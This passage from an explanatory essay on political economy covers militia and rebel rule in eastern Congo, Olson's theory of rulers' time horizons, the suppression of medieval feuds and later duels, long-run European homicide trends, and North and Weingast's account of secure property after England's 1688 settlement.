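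Settled rule did not always make people better off. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by the cattle households acquired, the weddings they celebrated and the number of people who moved to the village. Villages under a local or regional militia scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than villages with no armed ruler, and those under Congolese army units, which ran illegal protection rackets, scored 0.32 higher. Villages under groups that represented foreign ethnic interests did no better than villages with no armed ruler.

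Armed groups may have settled in places that were already about to prosper. To address this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a peace agreement that made several groups withdraw. This method gave an even larger estimated gain from militia rule, 0.71, and again no reliable gain from rule by the main outside group. Self-interest alone does not easily explain the difference, because an outsider who taxes a village has the same reason to want it rich. In his model, some rulers can also care about the people they rule. Militiamen often belonged to the same ethnic group as the village chief, and households were far more likely to see a village militia as legitimate than an outside group.

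### When the army drove out the tax collectors

Rising prices change many things at once, so they cannot show that a ruler's horizon matters. A military operation in 2009 comes closer to showing this. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues studied the district of Basile, where a Rwandan rebel group called the FDLR had controlled most villages since 2005. The rebels collected a poll tax in 94 percent of their villages and road tolls in 83 percent. They took about $65 a year from each household, which the researchers roughly estimated at 7 to 11 percent of income, far below the 50 percent in the arithmetic above. The rebels also held trials. Armed groups of any kind attacked these villages about half as often as villages elsewhere, and some chiefs had sought out the rebels for protection.

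The government launched the operation, called Kimia II, as a concession to Rwanda, not in response to events in Basile. The Congolese army sent about 22,000 soldiers, and the United Nations 8,000 more, against at most 4,000 rebels. The FDLR left its villages without a fight and moved into the surrounding forest. The army took over the villages but often stayed in distant barracks, so the rebels could still raid the people they had been taxing.

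The rebels raided the villages often. Before the operation, 7 percent of the villages suffered an FDLR attack in a typical year. The operation raised that figure by 24 percentage points relative to other villages, and pillage accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase. The share of villages suffering kidnappings in a given year, usually of men to carry the loot, rose by 23 points. The share suffering plunder rose by 20 points, and the share suffering rape by 12. The raids lasted four to five years, until the army had established firm control and the rebels had moved to another province.

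Henn and colleagues calculated that rebels took goods worth about $5,465 in one pillage, while taxing a village brought in about $17,900 a year, or $1,490 a month. Taxes therefore matched the value of a pillage after 3.7 months, and a group that expected to lose the village sooner would gain more by plundering it. One villager said of armed men who don't hold a place for long that "there is nothing for them to save".

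Revenge and a general shortage of money explain the raids less well. The rebels used informers to find and target the rich, whereas revenge would have led them to single out officials, fighters and relatives of chiefs. Raids also did not increase in villages the rebels still taxed regularly, as they should have if the rebels had simply been short of money. The researchers interviewed 22 former FDLR members about 51 attacks, and the descriptions suggested that pillage was the motive in 42. The study covers one armed group and only 18 surveyed villages in Basile, though the researchers later added more villages and found the same pattern. It is about as good a test of Olson's claim about short horizons as anyone is likely to get from a war.

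The operation left villagers in much more danger, but it reduced what they paid. Household payments to armed men, including stolen goods, fell by about $24 a year because soldiers and officials collected less in illegal taxes than the rebels had.

A few years earlier, the government had recovered territory by giving places in the national army to rebels who signed the Sun City agreement, which ended the Second Congo War around 2004. Three years later, those groups controlled less than 10 percent of the villages they had held, down from about 90 percent. Violence in those villages did not rise and seems to have fallen. But many new armed groups formed in the following years, some of them demanding army posts of their own, and former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army and led mutinies. Henn and colleagues suggest that people learned from the deal that taking up arms could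 get them a government job. The timing supports this, but other events in that chaotic decade could also explain why new groups formed.

### Secure rulers who ruined their subjects

Expecting to rule for a long time does not always make rulers careful with their subjects. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union until he died in 1953, and Mao ruled China until he died in 1976. Stalin's seizure of peasant land and grain helped cause a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the countryside, led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

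Olson answered, in a note to his article, that his theory covers communist rulers if one adds a detail about how they taxed. He credited Stalin with a method that let the state take a larger share of output than any earlier regime had. Roughly, the state paid very little for ordinary work and more for extra effort, so people kept working although they were poor. This helps to explain how a poor country could afford so many tanks. It does not explain the famines, because the state lost the taxes and grain that the dead peasants would have produced.

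According to McGuire's 2015 article, the model assumes that the ruler keeps power indefinitely without spending anything to do so, that his government has no internal conflicts, and that he knows exactly how people will respond to his decisions. Mao lacked that knowledge. Local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state collected grain as if they did. Rulers also have to spend resources to keep power, and one who fears that rich farmers might pay for a rebellion has a reason to keep them poor. The longer he hopes to rule, the more he may care about this, so a long horizon can hurt his subjects.

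The two halves of Olson's argument therefore have unequal support. Evidence from the Congo supports the claim that rulers who expect to leave soon will plunder. The claim that rulers who expect to stay will refrain holds only under further conditions, such as reliable information and a ruler who does not fear his subjects' prosperity. Olson himself did not think a long reign made property safe, and wrote that history offers no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts.

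Olson accepted that rulers also want things other than revenue, and thought that most of the harm autocrats do comes from their appetite for armies, prestige and territory. His theory works well enough for goals that money can buy, because a king who wants a war still wants taxes to pay for it. It works badly when the goal is itself destructive, because a ruler who wants to wipe out a class or a religious minority will accept the loss of their taxes.

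### Better off than whom?

Olson's model does not guarantee his claim that an autocrat's subjects are better off than they would be under anarchy. In the previous section's trap, the 100 villagers produced 400 and earned 4 each. If a conqueror stops the robbing and taxes them at his preferred rate of 50 percent, output rises to 500, but he takes 250 and leaves the villagers 2.5 each. They would do as well as before only if his roads and courts raised the village's potential output from 1,000 to 1,600. These numbers are invented, and real anarchy can be far worse, with people killed as well as robbed. McGuire and Olson often assume that an economy without public goods produces nothing at all, which makes any ruler an improvement.

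By Olson's own account, there was also an alternative to both anarchy and a ruler. For most of human history, small bands kept the peace without a ruler, and nobody in them paid a monopoly rent. Olson argued that states replaced these bands because farming allowed populations to grow too large for consensus. But he also cited the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who found that the earliest states arose mainly on good farmland hemmed in by deserts, mountains or sea. Such land was easier for a ruler to defend and harder for defeated people to leave. If they stayed because they had nowhere else to farm, their staying is poor evidence that the ruler had made them better off.

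## How private war, feuding and duelling were suppressed

A ruler who drove out the bandits still had armed subjects who fought each other. In much of medieval Europe, a nobleman could lawfully make war on another over a debt, a boundary or an insult, and the villagers who worked the land suffered most of the damage. Rulers took centuries to end private war, partly because it was useful to people whom no court could help.

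### What a feud was for

In *The economics of feuding in late medieval Germany*, Volckart (2004) argued that the threat of a feud helped people to trade across time and distance in a country where nobody held a monopoly of force and merchants had no law of their own that could compel payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifteenth-century knight borrows 100 gulden, a gold coin, and promises to pay back 110 after the harvest. No court can make him pay. If the lender can do nothing either, the knight gains by keeping the money, and a lender who foresees this will not lend. But if the lender could burn barns and drive off cattle worth 150 to the knight, at a cost to himself of 60, the knight does better to pay. The threat of a feud makes his promise a credible commitment, which others believe because breaking it would cost him more than keeping it.

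The threat works only if the lender would carry it out. He would spend 60 to recover 110, but not to recover 50, and the knight knows this. But the lender may fight over the 50 if other debtors are watching, because letting it go would show them that they can cheat him too. Feuds over small sums or insults could therefore make sense as a way for a man to show that he would fight back if robbed.

This helps explain whom nobles fought. According to Zmora, in *The Feud in Early Modern Germany*, they feuded mostly with neighbours, relatives and their own feudal lords, and rarely with strangers. *Reputation as a common source of cooperation and violent conflict* describes these opponents as people whose goodwill could benefit a noble greatly. But they were also the people who owed him things and whose opinion of him mattered most.

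Some scholars treat feud as a form of order in itself. The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued this in 1955 from studies of the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. Nuer men married outside their own kin and often lived among other kin groups, so a killing left some neighbours with ties to both sides. Those neighbours had good reason to press the families to accept cattle as compensation.

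Iceland had an unusually complete system of private enforcement. From 930 until the 1260s it had laws and courts but no king, army or police. A man who won his case at the yearly assembly had to collect the award himself, though a poor man could hand his claim to someone strong enough to pursue it. If the loser refused to pay, the court could declare him an outlaw, and anybody could kill him without penalty. The legal historian William Ian Miller, in his 1990 book on the sagas, described feuding families as keeping a kind of account of injuries given and received, while neighbours pushed for arbitration.

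Iceland's system of chieftaincies lasted for more than three centuries. It needed many chieftains of roughly equal strength, so that a farmer badly served by one could go to another. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families had acquired most of the chieftaincies. They fought one another for decades, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the king of Norway.

The Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued in 1939 that the German feud, too, was a lawful way of pursuing a right. In *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud*, Sharp (2024) traces how postwar historians who built on Brunner came to sanitize it. In *The Late Medieval Feud as Entrepreneurial Endeavor*, Sharp describes feuding as a business that drew plunder, tribute and ransom from rural communities. The victims saw it similarly at the time. *The struggle over the feud in early modern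 Germany* quotes a Roman cardinal for whom "all Germany is a gang of bandits".

Sharp's point changes the calculation in the example. The knight owns the barns, but much of the grain and cattle belongs to tenants who borrowed nothing. A lender who can frighten a debtor into paying 110 can also frighten a weaker neighbour who owes nothing into paying 50. Volckart may be right that feuds made some bargains possible, and Sharp that they were a way of robbing peasants, because the same threat of violence served both purposes and worked whether or not the claim was valid.

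### Truces, notice and the ban of 1495

Bishops and rulers started by limiting private war, since they were too weak to forbid it. From the late tenth century, church councils in France made lords swear to spare peasants, clergy and livestock. In 1027 a council in the eastern Pyrenees banned fighting from Saturday evening to Monday morning, and later councils extended the truce to begin on Wednesday evening. The penalty was excommunication. It was easy to tell whether a lord had broken these rules, which was useful at a time when competing claims to land were hard to settle.

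Rules requiring notice worked in the same way. In 1235 Emperor Frederick II decreed at Mainz that an injured man must first take his case to a judge. If he got no justice there, he could declare a feud, but he had to declare it by daylight and then wait three days. With three days' warning, a lord had less need to keep a full garrison all year, and friends of both sides had time to mediate. The rule also made an unannounced attacker a common robber, whom others could punish without taking sides in the quarrel.

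In 1495 the emperor Maximilian I and the estates of the Holy Roman Empire (the princes, bishops and cities who met in its assembly) permanently prohibited all feuds. The same year they set up the Imperial Chamber Court. Without a court, the lender in the example would have had no way to recover his 110 gulden once feuding was prohibited. Anyone who feuded now risked the imperial ban, which put him outside the protection of the law.

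The court had no soldiers, however, and the estates were slow to pay for its judges. Nobles went on feuding well into the sixteenth century. In 1522 the knight Franz von Sickingen declared a feud against the archbishop of Trier and marched on the city with several thousand men. Three princes with better artillery defeated him, and he died of his wounds in his castle the next year. The empire came to rely on this kind of enforcement and made regional groups of territories responsible for carrying out the court's judgments. The larger princes therefore made the ban effective, and they had the most to gain from disarming lesser nobles.

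Courts also changed how they dealt with killing. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, the butcher Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid the victim's family and went on living a respectable life. Eisner (2003) uses the case in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* to show how far courts accepted that a man had to answer an insult. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges across continental Europe stopped letting families settle such killings and began to punish the killers as criminals.

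### Making it pointless to fight

A weak court has trouble finding out who started a fight, because each side blames the other. Some sixteenth-century Japanese warlords avoided this problem by punishing both sides regardless of fault. The Imagawa family's law code of 1526 made the penalty death. This rule could encourage bullies to provoke people who dared not defend themselves, so the code promised lenient treatment to a man who held back when attacked.

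The rule of punishing both sides in a fight strongly shaped people's sense of justice. In 1701 a lord named Asano drew his sword on a court official, Kira, in the shogun's castle. The shogun's government ordered Asano to kill himself that day and let Kira go unpunished, since he had not fought back. Many contemporaries thought this broke the rule. Asano's former retainers evidently thought justice was still owed, and broke into Kira's house and killed him. The government ordered them to kill themselves too.

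Rulers also took away the means of fighting. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who completed the unification of Japan, ordered peasants to hand in their swords in 1588, and the Tokugawa shogunate restricted each lord to a single castle in 1615. Louis XIII of France ordered the demolition of fortresses away from the frontiers in 1626. Walls had made fighting less decisive, in Hirshleifer's sense, so a minor lord behind them could defy a much richer king. Without them, the king's advantage was overwhelming, and a sensible lord would not fight him.

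Other rulers made peace worth more to the nobles than war. A nobleman who lived on a royal pension or a post at court would lose it if he raided his neighbour. At Versailles, Louis XIV's courtiers competed for such favours within sight of the king. The shoguns made their lords spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and keep their wives and heirs there permanently. The families served as hostages, and the cost of travel and two households left the lords with less to spend on soldiers.

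A growing state can be more dangerous for a time than one that leaves people alone. According to Broadstreet, a blog about history and political economy, the relay stations that carried the French king's post let the crown enforce taxes, justice and conscription in places it had barely reached before. This cut into local interests, and the crown often still lacked the strength or legitimacy to deter resistance, so there were periodic violent revolts.

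### Why gentlemen went on duelling

Duels survived these measures. Kings banned them and sometimes enforced the ban. In 1627 Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister, had the count of Bouteville beheaded for fighting a duel in the middle of Paris. Yet according to Allen and Reed's *The Duel of Honor* (2006), duelling lasted from about 1500 to about 1900, even though it was illegal.

A gentleman who receives a challenge can fight or refuse. Let *p* be the chance that he dies, *D* the value he puts on his life, *q* the chance that a court punishes him, *L* the penalty and *S* what he loses in standing if he refuses. He fights if

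*pD* + *qL* < *S*.

Lawmakers mostly raised the legal penalty for duelling, *L*. But judges and juries rarely convicted a gentleman who had fought fairly, so the chance of conviction, *q*, was close to zero and a harsher penalty made little difference. The social penalty for refusing to fight, *S*, was very large. Samuel Johnson remarked in the eighteenth century that men had agreed to banish from their society anyone who put up with an affront without fighting.

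Economists disagree about why *S* was so large. Allen and Reed argue that duels showed patrons how much a man had invested in friendships and a good name, which they could not see directly. Ministers filled high offices through patronage and wanted men who had invested heavily, since such men had a lot to lose by betraying them. Only a man with that much to lose would accept a small risk of death to keep it, so accepting a challenge revealed his investment. If this is right, duelling should have faded as appointment by merit replaced patronage, but the timing in England fits only loosely. Most of the civil service opened its posts to competitive examination only in 1870, a generation after English gentlemen had stopped duelling.

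Kingston and Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, argue that men fought to keep their personal credit as well as their social standing. Ahn, Shea and Sandford (2023), in *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor*, checked both theories against the American South. They found no duels that led to patronage appointments. They also collected 130 duels that two newspapers reported in the early 1860s. Among those with a known cause, just over a third arose from politics and about 6 percent from money. The small share over money counts against a narrow version of the credit theory, though a merchant called a liar in a newspaper might fight to protect his credit without anyone mentioning a debt.

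Ahn and colleagues' own explanation is that the risk of a duel kept public argument civil. They identified 56 United States senators who took part in at least one affair of honour, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated duelling. Only three of them died. One contemporary put the risk of death at one in fourteen. Duellists chose short, smooth-bore pistols although more accurate weapons were available, which gave a good shot little advantage over a bad one. In Ahn and colleagues' model, duelling works because the danger is moderate. If duels were too deadly, nobody would issue a challenge and people could insult one another freely, and if they were too safe, nobody would fear a challenge. The model shows that duels could have improved manners, but the evidence that they did is weaker, since much of the testimony comes from Southern gentlemen defending their own custom.

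Most Southern states passed laws against duelling, with little effect, according to Jane Takes on History's *Dueling* (2024), a blog post. The practice then collapsed. At least five duels involving senators took place in each decade from 1800 to 1860, and none in the decade of the Civil War. Ahn and colleagues credit stronger courts and a stronger federal government. But the war also ended slavery and killed about one in eight white Confederate males aged 10 to 44, so the Southern evidence cannot be used to separate the effect of courts from the war's other effects. Jensen and Ramey (2020), in *Going postal*, come closer to isolating the effect of government by tracking the spread of federal post offices across the states in the nineteenth century. Men fought fewer duels where the network of post offices was denser. A post office is a reasonable sign that the government had arrived, but it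 also brought newspapers and trade, which may have changed manners independently of the courts.

Duels all but disappeared in Britain within about ten years of the army making it respectable to refuse one. In 1843 a lieutenant killed his brother-in-law, a colonel, in a duel, and the government refused the colonel's widow a pension. The next year the army changed its rules to declare that an honourable man could apologize for an insult, and that the man he had insulted could accept. Officers could then avoid a duel without losing their careers. In Germany, an officer who declined a challenge could still lose his commission, and officers went on duelling until the First World War, although the law forbade it there too.

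### Did people stop killing one another?

If rulers suppressed private violence, fewer people should have died of it. Eisner combined about 390 local estimates of homicide from more than ninety publications with modern national statistics. The estimated European average was 32 killings a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 41 in the fifteenth. It then fell to 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth, though the decline came at different times in different regions.

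| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12* |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

*Homicides a year per 100,000 people. An asterisk marks an average of fewer than five estimates.*

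Early homicide rates are uncertain. Medieval clerks did not count people, so historians have to guess the populations, and a wrong guess can badly distort a rate. One older study put Hertfordshire's population in the late sixteenth century at no more than 12,000. Newer work puts it at about 58,000, which lowers the county's early seventeenth-century homicide rate from 17.4 to 3.6 per 100,000. A much-quoted rate of 110 for Oxford in the 1340s is based on four years of records from a town of about 6,000 people. The historian excluded two other years, which had fewer recorded killings, because he thought their records were incomplete. England has no usable records between about 1350 and 1559.

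Other errors hide part of the fall in killings. In early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten brought a suspect to court, so court records from periods of poor policing miss most of the deaths. Modern medicine exaggerates the fall in violence, because it saves people who would once have died of their wounds, but it can explain little of the fall before the late nineteenth century. The best data series, from Kent, Amsterdam and Stockholm, support a large fall during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Estimates of medieval violence are much less certain, so it is unclear whether the total fall was tenfold or fiftyfold.

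The series also covers more than feuding. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45 percent of recorded homicides happened in or just outside taverns, and two of the 145 killings in a London court roll of 1278 followed a game of chess. Still, the nobility's part in violence changed as we would expect from the campaign against private war. Nobles made up about 4 percent of the population of fourteenth-century Venice but 22 percent of the people its courts dealt with for assault. In northern Europe, the upper classes seem to have given up violence from the sixteenth century onwards, while poor men in Amsterdam went on fighting with knives.

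Eisner concludes that the decline in homicide matches the growth of trust in the state better than the growth of the state's capacity to coerce. People who think a judge will treat them fairly have less need to settle matters themselves. If killing had declined simply because states took over the use of force, it should have declined first where the state was strongest. Instead, homicide fell earliest in the Low Countries, a loose association of largely independent units, and in England, which had a small bureaucracy and few soldiers. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants and stayed violent.

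Norbert Elias, a German sociologist writing in the 1930s, held that states and markets changed people's characters. In his account, warriors who became courtiers learned to control their tempers and plan ahead, and the rest of society copied them. This fits the upper classes' early withdrawal from violence, but not the fall in homicide in the Low Countries, which had no great absolutist court to copy. The theory is also hard to test because the self-control of past people cannot be measured, and inferring it from the falling homicide rate would make it circular to then use it to explain that fall.

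Adam Smith credited commerce with bringing order and good government to people who had lived at war with their neighbours. England and the Netherlands were commercial and grew peaceful early, but Florence and Venice, among the great trading cities of the Middle Ages, were no safer than other places. Trade may give people a reason to want peace but not the means to enforce it.

*Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026) isolates the state's role more clearly than earlier work. It covers violent encounters between settlers and more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Mineral discoveries drew settlers in ahead of any government, and the paper uses them to separate the effect of missing institutions from other causes. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no state capacity drove most of the conflicts, and the deaths stopped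 when state institutions arrived. But the United States had by then driven many tribes off their land, so their defeat explains some of the peace.

### When protection goes private again

In northern Albania, a customary code called the Kanun allowed a family to avenge a killing on the killer's male relatives. The communist government stamped out such feuds after the Second World War. When it fell in 1991, families revived old claims to land that the state had taken and others now farmed, and the courts could not settle them. In 1997 pyramid schemes collapsed, crowds looted the army's depots, and guns spread across the country. Feuds returned. Because the Kanun forbids killing a man in his own house, some boys stayed indoors for years and missed school. The revived feuds were also worse than the old ones, because few elders still had the authority to make avengers respect the code's limits.

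The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in 1993 that the Sicilian mafia is best understood as an industry that sells protection. In the nineteenth century, feudal estates in western Sicily came onto the market, and many new owners needed someone to guard their land and enforce their bargains. They did not trust the police or the courts, and men who had once worked as guards for the barons offered to do it.

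Unlike impartial protection, this kind goes only to those who pay for it. A buyer who pays a mafioso can trust the seller not to cheat him, but the mafioso may also help the buyer cheat someone who has not paid. The mafioso gains from an occasional fraud or fire, because people pay him only while they distrust one another. A ruler who taxes everybody in a territory has much less reason to want such things.

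Blattman, Duncan and colleagues estimate that criminal groups provide basic order, protect property and settle disputes for tens of millions of people today. In Medellín, Colombia, changes to internal boundaries in 1987 left some blocks nearer to the city's security services than others. They found that three decades later gangs governed more in the nearer blocks, mainly where drugs were profitable. Gang leaders explained that police stay away from orderly neighbourhoods. More police may therefore lead gangs to settle more of their residents' disputes.

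Replacing the justice that a gang provides may work better than just adding police. In *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War*, Blair, Moscoso and colleagues evaluated a Colombian programme that helped the state and village authorities handle disputes together in areas once ruled by the FARC, the country's largest rebel group. The quality of local dispute resolution improved.

States that win the monopoly of force can also use it to kill on a scale that no feuding nobleman could match. Homicide statistics leave out war. Around 40 million Europeans, out of some 550 million, died in the Second World War, which works out at more than 1,000 a year for every 100,000 people, against an average of 41 for homicide in Eisner's worst century. (Medieval homicide counts leave out war too, so the comparison flatters the Middle Ages.)

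Disarmament can also leave people defenceless against their own ruler. France's Protestants, the Huguenots, held fortified towns under a royal guarantee until Louis XIII defeated them in 1629 and had the walls torn down. From 1681 his son, Louis XIV, lodged soldiers in Huguenot homes and let them wreck and steal until the families converted. In 1685 he withdrew the remaining guarantees, and perhaps 200,000 Huguenots fled abroad, many leaving their property behind.

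## Property secure against neighbours and rulers

Louis XIV lodged soldiers in Huguenot homes, and those soldiers served the same state that had ended private war in France. A state strong enough to stop robbers is also strong enough to rob its subjects. In 1995 the political scientist Barry Weingast called this the fundamental dilemma of an economic system. A government too weak to take a miller's mill is usually also too weak to stop bandits from burning it. The miller therefore needs a ruler who is strong enough to protect her but would lose by using that strength against her.

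### Why a king's word was not enough

In 1617 James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 in London at 10 percent and promised to repay it after a year. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the crown lowered the rate to 8 percent without asking the lenders, and it did not repay them until 1628.

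North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked why a king would treat his lenders like this when he would want to borrow again. A ruler who repays gets another loan, and economists had often assumed that this was reason enough to repay. A simple formula shows when it is. Let *D* be what the king saves by defaulting and *B* the yearly benefit of being able to borrow. Let *δ* be the weight he puts on next year's benefit compared with this year's. If a default would end his credit for good, he repays when

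*δB*/(1 − *δ*) > *D*.

Suppose the ruler would save 100 by defaulting and credit is worth 20 a year to him. If *δ* is 0.9, his future credit is worth 180 and he repays. If he is losing a war and fears for his throne, *δ* might fall to 0.8, which makes his future credit worth only 80, so he defaults. War also makes him need money more urgently, so his concern for his reputation protects lenders least when they are most at risk. North and Weingast made this argument in words, and pointed to a long history of rulers who broke their promises during major wars.

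An institution can add a further penalty, *P*, which the king suffers if he defaults:

*δB*/(1 − *δ*) + *P* > *D*.

In the example, any penalty above 20 would make even the desperate king repay. North and Weingast argued that English monarchs began to face such a penalty after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange.

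### What changed in 1688

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, never had enough money. They sold crown lands that had once produced about half of their annual revenue, and each sale reduced their later income. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, but he sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety, and many of the merchants went bankrupt.

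The law did little to stop this. Parliament banned new monopolies in 1624, but the crown found ways round the ban. The king paid the judges and dismissed chief justices who ruled against him. If a case still went badly, he could win it in the Star Chamber, a royal court that had final authority over the crown's powers. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the civil war that followed and the execution of Charles I did not end the problem. The monarchy returned in 1660, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than £1 million of debt.

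The settlement after 1688 restrained the crown through money, judges and the threat of removal. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it kept the crown's other income small. It also gained the right to check how the government had spent the money Parliament granted. In return, it gave William enough money to fight a major war against France, and this funding removed the crown's main motive for seizing property. Judges now kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them. Parliament had removed two kings within forty years, so a third king had reason to take the threat seriously.

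North and Weingast then asked why Parliament did not start behaving like the Stuarts, since its members were no more virtuous than the king. One reason was that the crown, Parliament and the courts now had to cooperate to grant a favour to a private group. Only the crown could propose spending, and only Parliament could approve it. The institutions that had enforced royal monopolies were also gone, and many interests would have fought an attempt to rebuild them. Parliament also represented owners of wealth, who wanted the courts left alone. These owners were the first to enjoy the new security, and most English people had no vote.

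Lenders noticed the change. The government's debt was about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million in 1697, or around 40 percent of national income. Each new long-term loan came with a tax that Parliament had set aside to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to one loan formed the Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government had stopped paying interest. A default would thus have wrecked the institution through which the government borrowed. These are some of the loans that North and Weingast listed:

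| Year | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| 1697 | £1,400,000 | 6.3% |
| 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |

### Did anyone else notice?

If property in general had become safer, its price should have risen. A farm that yields £5 a year sells for £100 to a buyer who accepts a 5 percent return. If buyers fear that the king might seize it, they may insist on 10 percent and pay only £50. The economic historian Gregory Clark used this reasoning in 1996 to test North and Weingast's claim. He collected the returns that English charities had earned on land, houses, tithes and private bonds between 1540 and 1837, and looked for changes around political events in the seventeenth century. He found none, not even during the civil war, and concluded that for most private investors "nothing special happened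 in 1688".

The interest rates are also less impressive than they look. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that Britain's rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. This fits North and Weingast's own list, where the lowest rates date from the 1730s. Sussman and Yafeh also found that British rates moved together with Dutch rates, and that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Rates had also been falling before 1688. In *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, Sussman shows that the City of London's borrowing costs fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, and he credits about half of this to closer links with Amsterdam's capital market.

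The political scientist Gary Cox also defends 1688 as a turning point, but *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) credits different reforms from those that North and Weingast emphasized. In a later chapter, *Property Rights* (2016), he accepts that the common-law courts had protected ordinary land and goods reasonably well since the Middle Ages, so Clark was right to find no change there. But those courts had not covered rights to trade overseas or to develop property, for instance by making a river navigable. These rights had depended on courtiers as well as on Parliament.

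This version can be tested. Bogart (2010), in *Did the Glorious Revolution Contribute to the Transport Revolution?*, found that investment in roads and rivers rose substantially in the mid-1690s, after the rights of the people undertaking these projects became more secure.

Clark's charities may also have escaped a danger that other landowners faced. When someone who held land from the king by an old military tenure died and left a child as heir, the Court of Wards could take control of both the child and the land. Bottomley shows in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution* that this happened often, that the court's demands were arbitrary and frequently heavy, and that they lowered the value of such land. A charity could not leave a child heir, so its land did not face this risk. But Parliament abolished the court in 1646, so this improvement came too early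 to be credited to 1688.

Others doubt that security was the main achievement. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, argues that the revolution mattered because it produced a solid coalition of elites who agreed on religion, foreign policy and the king's powers, and so brought peace at home. *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, an essay in Works in Progress, goes further and argues that Parliament helped by untangling property rights that had become too strong. A canal needs land from many owners, and any one of them can block it by refusing to sell. An owner who has to sell at a fair price under a public law is still fairly secure, though not completely.

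The critics seem right about ordinary property, and North and Weingast about public debt. North and Weingast's best evidence is the amount that people lent. High interest rates reflect the risks lenders saw, as they would during a long war, but under the early Stuarts people had often lent only because the king threatened them. The claim that the settlement made the whole economy grow is harder to defend, and Koyama notes that sustained growth in Britain had already begun in the seventeenth century.

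### Why the limits hold

A written constitution cannot by itself stop a king with an army. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that constitutional limits hold when officials expect citizens to resist violations together. He treated this resistance as a coordination problem among groups that want different things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that merchants and landowners in a kingdom each have 8 units of wealth. The king can take 6 from either group. Resisting costs a group 1 and works only if both groups resist. If the king robs the merchants and they resist alone, they end up with 1 instead of 2, so they submit. If the landowners help, the king fails and both groups keep 7, but the landowners would keep 8 by not helping.

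The landowners gain by helping the merchants only if it protects them later. Giving up 1 now is worthwhile if it stops the king from taking 6 from them next year. The king can weaken this motive by giving them 2 of the 6 he takes from the merchants, which leaves him with 4 and the landowners' support. Most successful tyrants have had such allies, and Weingast thought the groups would find it hard to overcome this tactic without something to coordinate them.

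They also have to agree on what counts as a breach. If the merchants object to taxes without Parliament's consent and the landowners object only to the seizure of land, the king can levy the tax because the landowners won't help the merchants resist. Before 1688 the two English parties, the Whigs and the Tories, disagreed in this way about the limits of royal power. James II, continuing a campaign his brother had begun, drove Whigs out of Parliament by rewriting the charters of the boroughs that elected them. When he then turned on the Tories who had supported him, the two parties joined to remove him. Their Declaration of Rights listed what a king must not do, including raising money without Parliament, so anyone could recognize a breach and expect others to recognize it.

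A list cannot cover every dispute, though. *What Is Law?* (2012), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Weingast, models a seller who may cheat either of two buyers. Only a boycott by both would hurt him enough to keep him honest. But each buyer has her own idea of what cheating is. One thinks cloth a shade too dark is a fraud, and the other thinks it is bad luck. They therefore need somebody to decide in public which conduct is wrong, so that each knows when the other will stop buying.

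Impartiality follows from the buyers' incentives. A buyer who joins a boycott over somebody else's cloth accepts a loss today because she expects the same rulings to protect her later. If the judge always sided with the other buyer's family, she would have no reason to join. Nor would she join if the rulings were secret or changed every month, because she could not tell whether they would ever help her. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that many features people admire in law, such as public reasons and general rules, are what a court needs when it relies on ordinary people to enforce its decisions. *What is Law?*, a review on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, describes their article as part of a project to separate the idea of law from the state.

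The model works best where people can withdraw something the offender needs, such as their business. It is less useful for explaining the behaviour of an offender who doesn't depend on them, such as a ruler with oil wells, or how a divided society first comes to share a judge.

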